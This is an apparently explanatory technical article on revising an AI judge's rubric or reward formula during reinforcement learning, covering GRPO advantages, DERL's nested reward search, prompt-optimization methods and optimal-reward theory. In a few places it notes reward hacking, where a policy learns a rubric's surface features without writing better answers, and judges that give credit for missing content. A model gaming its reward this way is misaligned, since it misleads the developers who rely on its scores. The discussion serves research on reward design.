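# Tuning an AI judge's instructions by how well the trained model performs

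## What is being tuned, and by what score

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. A short program can grade mathematics or code by comparing the answer with a key or running tests. Medical advice and research reports have no answer key, so a second language model often grades them by following written instructions. In the simplest case, someone writes those instructions once, before training begins. Many recent systems revise them during training and use some measurement to decide which changes to keep.

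*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes such a system for medical questions. The model being trained, the *policy*, reads a patient's question and writes several answers. A second model, the *judge*, scores each answer against a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. For one of the training sets, a collection of clinical conversations called HealthBench, physicians wrote the starting criteria and assigned points to each, with negative points for faults. The *training reward*, the number that training is meant to increase, combines the judge's scores with a separate check on whether the answer contains the relevant facts.

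Training pauses after a fixed number of updates so the system can revise the rubric. The system gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, and it rewrites loosely worded criteria. For example, a vague remark about regions can satisfy "considers the patient's location" but not "asks for the patient's location". The next stage of training uses the edited rubric. By the end of one run, the system had revised 45 percent of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria at least once.

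Training the policy under a given rubric is the *inner loop*. The *outer loop* changes the rubric in response to what the inner loop produced, to raise a measurement called the *outer score*. φ stands for everything the outer loop may change: the wording of the criteria, their weights, and the prompt that explains how to apply them. The judge's own parameters typically stay frozen, so φ is text and numbers that a person could read. Some systems edit φ directly, and others train another model to write it.

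### From criteria to a score

A rubric becomes a reward by weighted counting. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use this formula, as do Liu, Jin and colleagues, in *The Rules of the Game*, a survey of rubric methods:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds criterion j met and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Gunjal and colleagues weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. They phrase a fault as something to avoid, with a weight of 0.9, so that avoiding it earns credit. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives faults negative weights and divides by the positive weights alone, which lets a bad answer score below zero.

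A judge can also read the whole rubric and return a single mark. This variant did best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but the mark doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

### One group of answers, worked through

The usual training method in this area is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which never uses a score by itself. It samples several answers to the same prompt and turns each score into an *advantage*:

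advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a patient who has had a stent fitted wants to know how frequent the follow-up visits should be, and if that differs from place to place. (The question comes from Fan and Yoon; the rubric and scores are invented for illustration, with Gunjal and colleagues' weights.) An answer should ask where the patient lives (1.0), give a typical interval between checkups (0.7) and note that schedules differ by region (0.3). The weights add up to 2.0. The policy writes four answers:

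| Answer | Criteria the judge credits | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks for the location, gives an interval, notes regional differences | all three | 1.00 | +1.35 |
| B: notes only that guidelines differ by region | location, regional differences | 0.65 | +0.41 |
| C: gives only an interval | interval | 0.35 | −0.41 |
| D: offers general reassurance | none | 0.00 | −1.35 |

The mean is 0.50. The deviations from it are +0.50, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.50. Their squares average 0.136, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.369. Dividing each deviation by 0.369 gives the last column. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) averages the squares over all n answers, as above, while *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides their sum by n − 1. With four answers, dividing by n − 1 shrinks the advantages to ±1.17 and ±0.35.

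Answer B should not have scored 0.65, because it doesn't ask where the patient lives. The judge mistook a remark about regions for that question. Without that credit, B scores 0.15, the group mean falls to 0.375, and B's advantage drops from +0.41 to −0.59, so training would make the answer less common instead of more common. Fan and Yoon found that judges are prone to this error. When they took answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted whatever the criterion required, GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 70 percent.

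Now let the policy improve until all four answers ask for the location, give an interval and note the regional differences. Every score is 1.00, the mean is 1.00, and every advantage is zero. The group adds nothing to the update. Four scores of 0.35 would have the same effect, as would four zeros. The judge may have graded every answer perfectly, and the policy still learns nothing from the grades. (Strictly, the formula now divides zero by zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator or, as in *SCOPE-RL* (2026), simply set the advantages to zero.)

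Ties like this are common. He and colleagues report that 28 to 45 percent of training batches collapsed in this way in their mathematics experiments, where a checker marks each answer right or wrong. Rubrics use a finer scale but still produce ties. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to both answer questions and write rubrics, alternating on a fixed schedule, and tested it on the same 100 prompts every 200 steps. Between 27 and 32 percent of groups had no spread in their scores at the checks through step 800, and 44 percent had none at step 1,000. Between steps 200 and 600, the share of rubrics in valid format rose from 70 to 99 percent, but the share of tied groups fell only from 32 to 27 percent.

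Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall size of the differences between scores. If the four scores in the table were ten times closer to their mean, the advantages would be the same. GRPO therefore updates the model as strongly when the scores barely differ as when they differ widely, whether the differences reflect quality or noise in the judge.

Developers have two practical reasons to change a rubric during training. The first is that as the policy improves, most of its answers meet criteria that once separated good from bad, so they receive similar rewards. *RARE* (2026), for example, replaces these saturated criteria with checks on the remaining differences in quality. The second, from Liu and colleagues, is that a policy trained on a fixed rubric may learn to match the rubric's surface features without writing better answers, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

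### A training run inside every evaluation

Given several candidate sets of instructions, which should the outer loop keep? The most direct answer is whichever set produces the best policy. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, put that into practice for reward formulas, though not for written rubrics. Their objective has one optimization nested inside another:

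choose φ to maximize Perf(θ∗(φ)), where θ∗(φ) is the policy trained under φ

Perf is the trained policy's success rate or accuracy on validation tasks that the inner loop did not train on. The inner loop raises the reward that φ defines, while the outer loop raises Perf, which φ affects only through the trained policy. The objective does not measure whether the judge scored any particular answer correctly.

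The idea is older than language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces it to Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who in 2009 distinguished the *reward* an agent learns to maximize from the *fitness* its designer uses to judge the result. For example, a designer might reward a robot for moving its gripper close to an object, but judge it only by how reliably it picks the object up.

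θ∗(φ) is defined as the best policy that the reward could produce, but in practice Cheng and colleagues use the policy they have after a fixed amount of training. The objective therefore depends partly on learning speed, so a sound reward that the policy learns slowly can score lower than a cruder one that it learns quickly.

Measuring Perf for each candidate takes a separate training run. For household tasks in a text simulation, Cheng and colleagues' basic search took 16 outer steps, with training runs of 40 epochs (passes through the training data). Even with one candidate per step, that would total 640 epochs, compared with 100 for the final policy. Most systems that tune written rubrics use an outer score that takes less compute to calculate.

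### Three signals for tuning the instructions

Agreement with trusted labels takes the least compute to measure because it requires no policy training. Developers collect pairs of answers, record which answer in each pair is better, and run the judge under the candidate instructions. *Judge accuracy* is the fraction of pairs in which the judge scores the better answer higher. Gunjal and colleagues measured it on pairs built from roughly 3,000 HealthBench prompts, each containing an answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered alternative. Giving the judge a rubric raised its accuracy at every judge size they tried. In the medical system above, Fan and Yoon keep a rewording only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel's verdicts on held-out answers and a separate review finds the original requirement intact.

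Papers of this kind often go on to train a policy and report its benchmark scores, so readers can easily think the rubrics were tuned on those scores. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves rubrics using pairwise evidence, then trains three policies with the finished rubrics. The policies got better, which is good evidence for the rubrics but played no part in tuning them. Fan and Yoon likewise report PubMedQA accuracy 6 to 20 points above that of GRPO with a static judge, from a single training run per configuration, but no edit to their rubric depended on that accuracy.

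Another signal is whether the reward gives the current policy something to learn from. The simplest measure, which appears in the worked example, is the spread of scores within a group. *EvoLM* (2026) trains its rubric writer without outside labels, rewarding rubrics that distinguish between answers. Ding and colleagues' reward for their rubric writer combines the standard deviation of the scores it produces, similarity to a reference rubric, and how much the policy's answers improve after one revision guided by the new rubric. Fan and Yoon's reweighting also partly belongs here, since it depends on where the policy still fails.

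This sort of signal depends on the policy, unlike judge accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes that whether a prompt draws answers of varying quality depends on the current policy as well as on the prompt. The same rubric and judge can therefore give a useful signal in one week of training and no useful signal in the next.

Some evidence suggests that the absence of ties predicts success. Across 245 training runs, He and colleagues found that the rate of tied groups early in training accounted for 62 percent of the variance in final accuracy. Two limitations weaken this finding as support for tuning rubrics by spread. The runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, and either difference could produce both ties and low accuracy. The rewards also came from a mathematics checker, so any spread meant that some answers were right and others wrong, which isn't guaranteed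 when a judge scores answers with a rubric.

The remaining signal is the trained policy's later score, which is Perf in the nested objective. Only tuning by this score counts as tuning by downstream success in the strict sense. Signs that there is something to learn serve as a substitute because full training runs are expensive, but whether the substitute works in a given system is an empirical question. *Optimsyn* (2026) comes close to the strict sense by tuning written rubrics on an estimate of how useful the resulting data is for training, but its rubrics guide a model that writes training examples rather than a judge.

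The three signals can easily disagree, so we need to ask what each one selects for and when that differs from judging correctly. A judge that rewarded only length would give different scores to almost any four answers, and a policy could learn to score higher within a few updates, but the judge would do badly on labelled pairs in which the better answer is often the shorter one. A rubric could also rank every labelled pair correctly and still give the same score to every answer in each group the current policy writes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the same tension in robotics, where a reward may be easy to optimize but poorly aligned with the designer's intent, or well aligned but too sparse to learn from. When the rubric is revised during training, it also shapes the policy whose answers shape the next rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided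 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that such coupling risks feedback loops and drifting criteria.

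## Choosing a reward by complete training runs

Cheng and colleagues built Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning (DERL) to carry out the nested objective. DERL tunes reward formulas based on the results of complete training runs, and no judge reads the answers.

A language model with 0.5 billion parameters, the *proposer*, writes the formulas by combining four *primitives*, short programs that each measure one thing about an attempt. In ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks, g₁ is 1 if the policy completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The policy also labels each action, for example as exploration or planning, and a rule scores whether the action fits its label. g₂, g₃ and g₄ are the averages of these scores over the first, middle and last third of the attempt. In mathematics, g₁ compares the final answer with the answer key, g₂ checks that the answer is in the required format,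 g₃ checks for markers such as "Step 1", and g₄ checks whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the output.

One outer step runs as follows:

1. The proposer writes eight formulas. A filter limits its output to primitive names, digits, parentheses and arithmetic operators.
2. Each formula serves as the training reward for its own copy of the policy, which GRPO trains on 80 percent of the training data.
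3. Each trained policy attempts the other 20 percent. Its success rate there becomes the formula's score. A formula that fails to execute scores zero.
4. GRPO updates the proposer, treating the eight formulas as a group of answers and their scores as rewards.

After the last outer step, Cheng and colleagues use that step's highest-scoring formula to train a fresh policy on all the training data, then test that policy on tasks the search never used. They call this version DERL-base. In a second version, DERL-full, each round of inner training continues from the previous round's best policy, so the search produces a sequence of formulas, one for each stage of training. They then train a fresh policy with the whole sequence.

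### Learning from scores alone

Let ψ be the proposer's parameters, πψ(φ) the probability that it writes formula φ, and v(φ) the validation score of the policy trained under φ. The outer loop tries to raise the expected score:

J(ψ) = Σ πψ(φ) v(φ), summed over all possible formulas

Only the probabilities depend on ψ. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the sum becomes an average over the formulas the proposer actually writes:

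∇J(ψ) = E[ v(φ) ∇ log πψ(φ) ]

This is the *score-function* gradient, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. Suppose the proposer writes formulas A and B with equal probability, and the policies trained on them succeed 90 and 60 percent of the time, so the expected score is 0.75. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises the expected score to 0.753. This update doesn't require knowing why A trained the better policy.

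The only derivative in the expression is that of the proposer's log-probability, and the validation score enters as a plain number. Ordinary differentiation would not work here, because a formula is a string of symbols with no small step between a plus sign and a multiplication sign, and the score comes out of hours of reinforcement learning. Some methods do differentiate through one or more policy updates, but they need a continuous φ and a short inner loop. Without a derivative of the score, the gradient estimate is noisier.

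In practice, DERL replaces v(φ) with the group advantage. Cheng and colleagues list the formulas from one ALFWorld run. In the first outer step, three formulas scored 0, one scored 0.023 and the other four scored between 0.850 and 0.895. The mean was 0.44, so the advantages were near +1 for the working formulas and near −1 for the failures. Three steps later, the mean had risen to 0.87 and the worst formula scored 0.824. By then, one score per formula was hardly enough to rank them, because a formula that the proposer wrote three times in that step scored 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879.

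### What two of the formulas reward

One formula from the search is

reward = g₁ + g₂ × (g₃ / 2) − g₄ / 3

Cheng and colleagues apply it to a successful six-step attempt with step scores 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. Averaging each pair of steps gives g₂ = 0.5, g₃ = 1 and g₄ = 0, so the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 1.25. The other rows of the table apply the same formula to invented attempts.

| Attempt | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | g₄ | Reward |
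|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, the paper's example | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Success, same but with well-labelled final steps | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Failure, same step scores as the paper's example | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lowest-scoring success possible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Highest-scoring failure possible | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The formula never rewards a failed attempt more than a successful one, despite its odd-looking penalty for well-labelled final steps. The step scores only distinguish successes from one another and failures from one another, which gives GRPO a learning signal when every attempt in a group has the same outcome.

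The highest-scoring formula in that run's first outer step behaves differently:

reward = g₁ × (g₂ + 2g₃/3) + (g₄ − 4(g₂ − 1)) − 2

Under this reward, a failure earns 2 if its first and last thirds score zero, while a success earns −0.33 if its first two thirds score perfectly and its last third scores zero. A check on labelled pairs of attempts could easily find that the reward ranks the failure higher. Yet the policy trained with it completed 89.5 percent of the validation tasks, possibly because the policy soon stopped labelling its early actions correctly. g₂ would then stay at zero, and completing the task would earn up to two-thirds of a point more than failing with the same step scores. The outer score depends only on what the trained policy can do, so the search can keep a reward that misranks attempts as long as the misranking does little harm in the actual training run.

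### Results on held-out tests

Cheng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary-school science experiments. They tested it on familiar situations, new variants of the same kinds of task, and kinds of task absent from training. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over four random seeds. RLVMR is a hand-designed reward for individual steps, and its figures are those its developers reported.

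| Test | Task success only | Equal average of primitives | RLVMR | DERL-base | DERL-full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar situations | 76.6 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, new variants | 71.1 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| ALFWorld, new kinds of task | 29.7 | 30.5 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar situations | 21.1 | 37.9 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 98.2 |
| ScienceWorld, new variants | 13.7 | 31.3 | 34.4 | 43.0 | 95.3 |
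| ScienceWorld, new kinds of task | 10.9 | 18.0 | 26.5 | 30.1 | 31.3 |

The equal average is the most useful comparison for DERL-base because it uses the same four primitives without any search. On ALFWorld, their confidence intervals overlap for familiar situations and for new variants. The search clearly helped only on new kinds of task, where the success rate more than doubled.

On ScienceWorld, DERL-full's success rate rose to 98.2 percent on familiar situations and 95.3 percent on new variants, but on new kinds of task it was barely above DERL-base's. The validation tasks that supplied the outer score came from the training set, so the search did not directly favour rewards that transfer to new kinds of task, although the rewards it found on ALFWorld did transfer.

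In mathematics, a reward for correct answers already works well, so a search has less room to improve on it. Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH. Rewarding only correct answers gave 82.6 percent on GSM8K and 58.8 on MATH. The equal average, which also rewards formatting and step markers, raised GSM8K to 86.5 but lowered MATH to 55.8. DERL-base reached 87.0 and 60.2. When the policy trained on MATH alone, DERL-base beat the correct-answer reward by only 0.3 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH.

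A search that trains dozens of policies might succeed because it tries many rewards. To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared DERL-base with random search and GPT-4o on GSM8K. All three had the same primitives, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a budget of seven outer steps with eight formulas each. Random search sampled formulas from the untrained proposer, while GPT-4o read the previous step's formulas and scores and wrote new ones. Final accuracy was 79.2 percent for DERL-base, 77.2 for GPT-4o and 76.5 for random search, compared with 75.8 for the plain correct-answer reward.

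The averages at each step explain the ranking. GPT-4o started ahead, with policies averaging 76.9 percent, and was still at 77.0 in the seventh and last step. The trained proposer's policies climbed from 75.1 to 78.3. Random search's average fluctuated, falling to 54.6 at one step. So updating the proposer helped at a fixed budget, at least on this benchmark. However, GPT-4o's prompt contained only the latest step's scores, and one with the whole history might have done better. The plain reward received no search budget.

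### A corrupted signal and a taste for stable formulas

In another test on GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues replaced the formatting check, g₂, with its negative, so that adding it to a formula penalized correct formatting. The proposer learned to give it a negative weight, which made it reward correct formatting again. Final accuracy was 77.8 percent, compared with 78.4 percent when the search had no formatting check and 75.8 percent with the plain reward.

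DERL could recover because its outer score is based on checking whether answers are correct. A formula that leads policies away from right answers lowers the validation score, and the proposer then writes it less often. The test is weaker evidence about correcting a judge, because a sign flip affects every answer alike and one negative weight cancels it. A judge that credits missing content, as in Fan and Yoon's deletion test, is wrong about some answers and right about others, so no single weight can correct it. The flipped primitive was also only a supplementary signal, and every formula could still use the intact correct-answer check, g₁.

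The stability result concerns how easily a policy can learn from a reward. Cheng and colleagues sorted the formulas from one ALFWorld run by their mathematical form. Products without normalization, such as g₁ × (g₂ + 0.2) × g₃, were common at first but became rare as weighted sums and bounded ratios replaced them. The proposer received only validation scores, so this preference came entirely from how well the policies trained. In a product, a single zero factor makes the whole reward zero. If g₁ is a factor, every failed attempt earns zero, and GRPO can't learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

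Cheng and colleagues also say the stable forms keep rewards from growing too large. That probably matters less here, since GRPO divides out the scale of the rewards in each group. One formula in the listed run, which scored 0.865, was g₁ plus a constant, plus 0.0001 × g₂ and even smaller multiples of g₃ and g₄. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ only because of the step scores, and GRPO scales these tiny differences up to nearly full-strength advantages.

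The search would favor stable formulas just as strongly whether or not a reward tracked the truth. This is acceptable in DERL because ease of learning raises the proposer's score only when it leads to verified successes. Flipping the outer score would be a much harsher test than flipping a primitive, since the same search would then select rewards that train policies to fail.

### What the search costs

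Each outer step uses eight formulas and so requires eight inner training runs. After all the outer steps, DERL-base needs one more run for the final policy.

| Task | Outer steps | Inner runs | Epochs spent on search | Epochs for the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 16 | 128 | 5,120 | 100 |
| ScienceWorld | 5 | 40 | 3,200 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 8 | 64 | 640 | 15 |

In each case the search takes at least 30 times as many epochs as the run it is meant to improve, though search epochs are shorter because they use only 80 percent of the data. One outer step on ALFWorld takes about 7.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The eight inner runs can proceed in parallel, so the slowest one determines the waiting time. Some rewards also lead policies to write longer outputs, and on mathematics tasks Cheng and colleagues stop any run that exceeds about 1.3 times the compute of ordinary training.

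DERL-full needs much less compute because it splits one training budget across its rounds, so the search uses about as much as eight full runs. Smaller groups also reduce compute. On GSM8K, using four formulas per step instead of eight cut the number of inner runs from 56 to 28 and gave the same score, 79.2 percent.

### Earlier reward searches and cheaper ones

In 2010, Scott Niekum, Andrew Barto and Lee Spector searched for reward functions using genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small programs and keeps the ones that perform best. Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2024, used a language model to write new candidate reward functions instead. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) credits Eureka with establishing the basic loop, in which a language model writes reward code and revises it using training feedback.

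*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes Eureka, in which a language model reads the simulator's source code and writes a batch of reward functions. After training, the model receives a text summary of how each component of the reward changed, and it revises the most promising candidates. A person still has to define the fitness function used to pick the best trained policy. Cardenoso and Caarls let language models write that function too, from a description of the task. This saves labour but removes the human-defined check. They also found that the average candidate reward failed, so a search needs several attempts to find a good one.

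Later methods use the same loop but search differently. *RF-Agent* (2026) organizes the candidates as a tree but still needs repeated policy training. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes a reward's numerical parameters using the trained policy's validation score.

A further example bears directly on truth and learnability. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates how much more often an expert visits a situation and takes a given action there than the policy does. A second function converts the logarithm of that ratio, x, into a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model write 200 such functions and trained a policy to convergence under each, which took three hours in a fast game simulator. Their outer score was how closely the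 policy's behaviour matched the expert's. The winner was

reward = 0.5 × sigmoid(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

One established method uses x itself as the reward, which preserves everything the classifier reports. The winning function compresses x into the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at low values of x. At x = −2, which Chirra and colleagues associate with near-random behaviour, it gives a reward of about 0.002, whereas GAIL, the best established method in that game, gives 0.127. The new function conveys less of the classifier's estimate because it discards differences among poor actions, yet policies trained with it came 20 percent closer to the expert than GAIL's. It also no longer corresponds to a valid measure of the kind from which researchers had derived the earlier rewards.

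Three hours is unusually fast, and where training is slow, developers screen candidates first. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) designs rewards for robots that move through crowds. It first checks whether each candidate ranks recorded robot paths the same way as simple rules that put success first and collisions last, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor. The next stage uses candidates to train small policies briefly, and only the final stage uses full training. In trials with randomized pedestrian behaviour, the resulting robot reached its goal 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 89.4 percent for a robot trained on a hand-designed reward. A robot trained on Eureka's reward, although chosen by full training runs, reached its goal only 86.7 percent of the time.

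*AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests proposals within a single training run because giving each its own run would take too much compute. Language-model agents watch the run and may change its reward, data or settings, while the evaluation stays fixed. Before a new reward rule goes live, the agents can replay stored answers to check whether it corrects past misjudgments without changing correct judgments. In one run the agents drafted 131 changes and deployed 20 plans. A single run shows what happened after each change but not what would have happened without it, because there is no parallel run for comparison.

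### The same loop for a judge's prompt

Existing methods for automated prompt search provide most of what is needed to tune written instructions. *P^2O* (2026) describes the problem as searching for the prompt that gives the best results on a set of inputs while the language model stays frozen. The common procedure, described in *KISS Sorcar* (2026), is to propose several prompts, score each on labelled examples, and carry the best into the next round.

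Two well-known methods differ in how they propose the next prompt. OPRO shows a language model earlier prompts and their scores, then asks for a better prompt. *GEPA* (2025) has the model read individual attempts at a task, including the reasoning and tool calls, and describe what went wrong. It also keeps a varied pool of prompts and combines lessons from them. It drops a prompt only if another does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percent on average and used as few as one thirty-fifth as many attempts.

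Tuning a judge this way would mean revising its rubric as the prompt. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to revise a judge's rubric in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. Their judge reads the record of an agent's attempt at a task, such as customer service, and predicts whether it succeeded. The outer score is the judge's agreement with the environment's own check, so the rubric is tuned for judge accuracy, without training a policy. On the customer-service tasks, agreement on validation examples rose from 65 to 77 percent. On test examples, the tuned rubric passed 11.5 percent of the failed attempts, compared with 17.3 percent for a generic judge. This was a difference of three attempts, and the overall difference in agreement was not statistically significant.

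Tuning the same rubric by full training runs would require changing only the scoring step. The system would train a policy under each candidate rubric and measure that policy on held-out tasks, instead of comparing verdicts with labels. The language model revising the rubric could read the training records, as Eureka's does, and identify which criteria the policy had learned to satisfy without improving. DERL's method would also work, since the score-function gradient applies to any text the proposer can write.

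Computation and the size of the search space are practical obstacles to tuning a judge's instructions this way. GEPA is efficient because it scores a prompt with a small number of attempts, but here every score would require an entire GRPO run. The judge adds more computation because it must read every answer, whereas DERL's primitives are short programs. For example, checking eight answers per question against ten criteria, one at a time, takes 80 judge calls per question. A single pass through 2,000 questions would take 160,000 calls, and a search with 56 inner runs would take about nine million. The space of possible rubrics is also far larger than the space of formulas. Cheng and colleagues restricted their proposer to arithmetic partly because free-form output would have left it with an unbounded set of choices.

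### Written rubrics and full runs so far

No system described in research preprints up to early December 2026 appears to automatically select a judge's written rubric by training a complete policy under each candidate. Several systems train a policy alongside the rubric search but don't use the results to choose the rubric.

*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to choosing a reward by complete training runs. It trains an agent to predict court judgments, and a judge scores the agent's searches for legal sources against written rubrics. After each round of training, a language model compares successful and failed attempts at the same case and proposes criteria that might explain the difference. The method keeps a criterion, old or new, only if it consistently gives higher scores to the searches from the better attempt in held-out pairs. It uses the policy's validation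 score to decide when to stop the rounds, but not to choose criteria. With equal numbers of training steps, the agent kept improving through three rounds with evolving rubrics, while its gains diminished with a fixed rubric. However, each round trains only one policy, so the method never chooses between rubrics by comparing the policies they produce.

In *RubricWorld* (2026), five models predict how many grading errors each edit would correct and how many it would introduce. The system then picks the edit with the most predicted corrections among those that stay within a limit on new errors. *RubricArmor* (2026) trains three policies on rubrics for 2,000 user queries, but like *Rubrics on Trial*, it does so to compare finished methods.

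*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) trains the judge's parameters, not its instructions. It acknowledges that training a separate policy with each judge would be the strongest test, but says this would take several full training runs. It therefore uses a tournament in which each judge picks the best of eight answers.

The closest thing to a full-run comparison of judge instructions is a set of experiments done by hand. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria fixed, varied how the judge had to apply them, and trained policies under each version. In one comparison, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Across two policies, two judges and four test sets, training with ratings gave the higher average score in 10 of 16 cases. With the stronger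 judge, it did so in seven of eight, even though that judge's ratings agreed with reference labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did. In another comparison, asking for the verdict before the explanation did best or tied for best in 12 of 16 cases.

Many of these differences are about the size of the variation between repeated runs. The test scores also came from a larger language model applying rubrics, so an automated search built on this design would tune one AI judge using another's scores. DERL's outer score, by contrast, counted completed tasks and answers that matched the answer key.

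## Why the best training judge need not be the most accurate

With the stronger judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ratings from 0 to 10 usually trained a better policy than true-or-false verdicts did, even though the ratings agreed with reference labels less often. This makes more sense if a reward is a tool for training a learner rather than a statement of what the designer wants. A learner with limited time, memory and foresight may achieve more of what the designer wants if it is rewarded for something else. Reinforcement learning researchers showed this in small simulations long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric.

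### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned their distinction between reward and fitness into a definition. The optimal reward is the reward r that leads to the highest expected fitness F:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)], where h is the learner's history when it trains on r

The average runs over the environments the learner might face. The definition doesn't require r* to resemble F. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls F's role evaluation and r's role guidance. DERL's nested objective has the same form, with Perf in place of F.

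In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for each time step when it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under each for 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it included a small penalty for thirst even though fitness doesn't. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst included such a penalty. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents ate too seldom.

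*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) linked this effect to the learner's limits. In the paper, an agent looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it eats one, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can't see a worm until it stands on the same square, and it keeps no record of where it has looked since it last ate. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible.

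| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Maximizes worms eaten | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Maximizes worms eaten plus a bonus for actions it hasn't tried lately | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked, for reference | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The agent that pursued the designer's goal did far worse than random movement. It probably kept returning to where it had last eaten because its model of the world was faulty, and the next worm never appears there. The best reward gave the novelty bonus a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. This reward is a poor measure of success because it mostly measures novelty, but the agent trained on it ate 65 percent as many worms as the agent with a memory.

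How much a special reward helps depends on the agent's limitations. In a related experiment, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Special rewards helped at intermediate planning depths. They made no difference at depth zero, where the agent moves at random, or at depth eight or more, where it can always plan a route to the worm. Bratman and colleagues give the general rule that, for an agent without limits, the optimal reward does no better than the designer's own objective. A language model in reinforcement learning is a limited learner because it typically gets a few hundred or a few thousand updates, each based on a small group of answers.

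Bratman and colleagues also ask whether a good reward is worth the computation needed to find it. They call it *weak mitigation* when a better reward than the designer's objective exists, and *strong mitigation* when spending part of a fixed computing budget on the search beats spending all of it on learning the task. They demonstrated the strong form in small grid worlds and in the board game Othello. DERL's results establish only the weak form, because training with the plain reward got none of the computing budget used for the search.

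Singh et al. and Sorg et al. chose reward formulas based on the results of complete learning runs, whereas Bratman et al.'s system adjusted the reward while the agent was acting. None of these studies involved written instructions.

### Changes that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward that differs from the goal can also mislead. Suppose a robot earns a point whenever it moves closer to a door and loses nothing when it moves away. It can then collect points forever by stepping back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids such problems. The designer picks any function Φ, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to each situation. A move from situation s to situation s′ then earns the extra reward

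γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which the learner discounts later rewards. If Φ rises toward the door, the robot gains by approaching and pays the gain back when it retreats. Over a complete attempt the bonuses cancel, apart from the potential of the starting situation, which the robot can't influence. (This assumes a potential of zero once the attempt is over.) The best policy therefore stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

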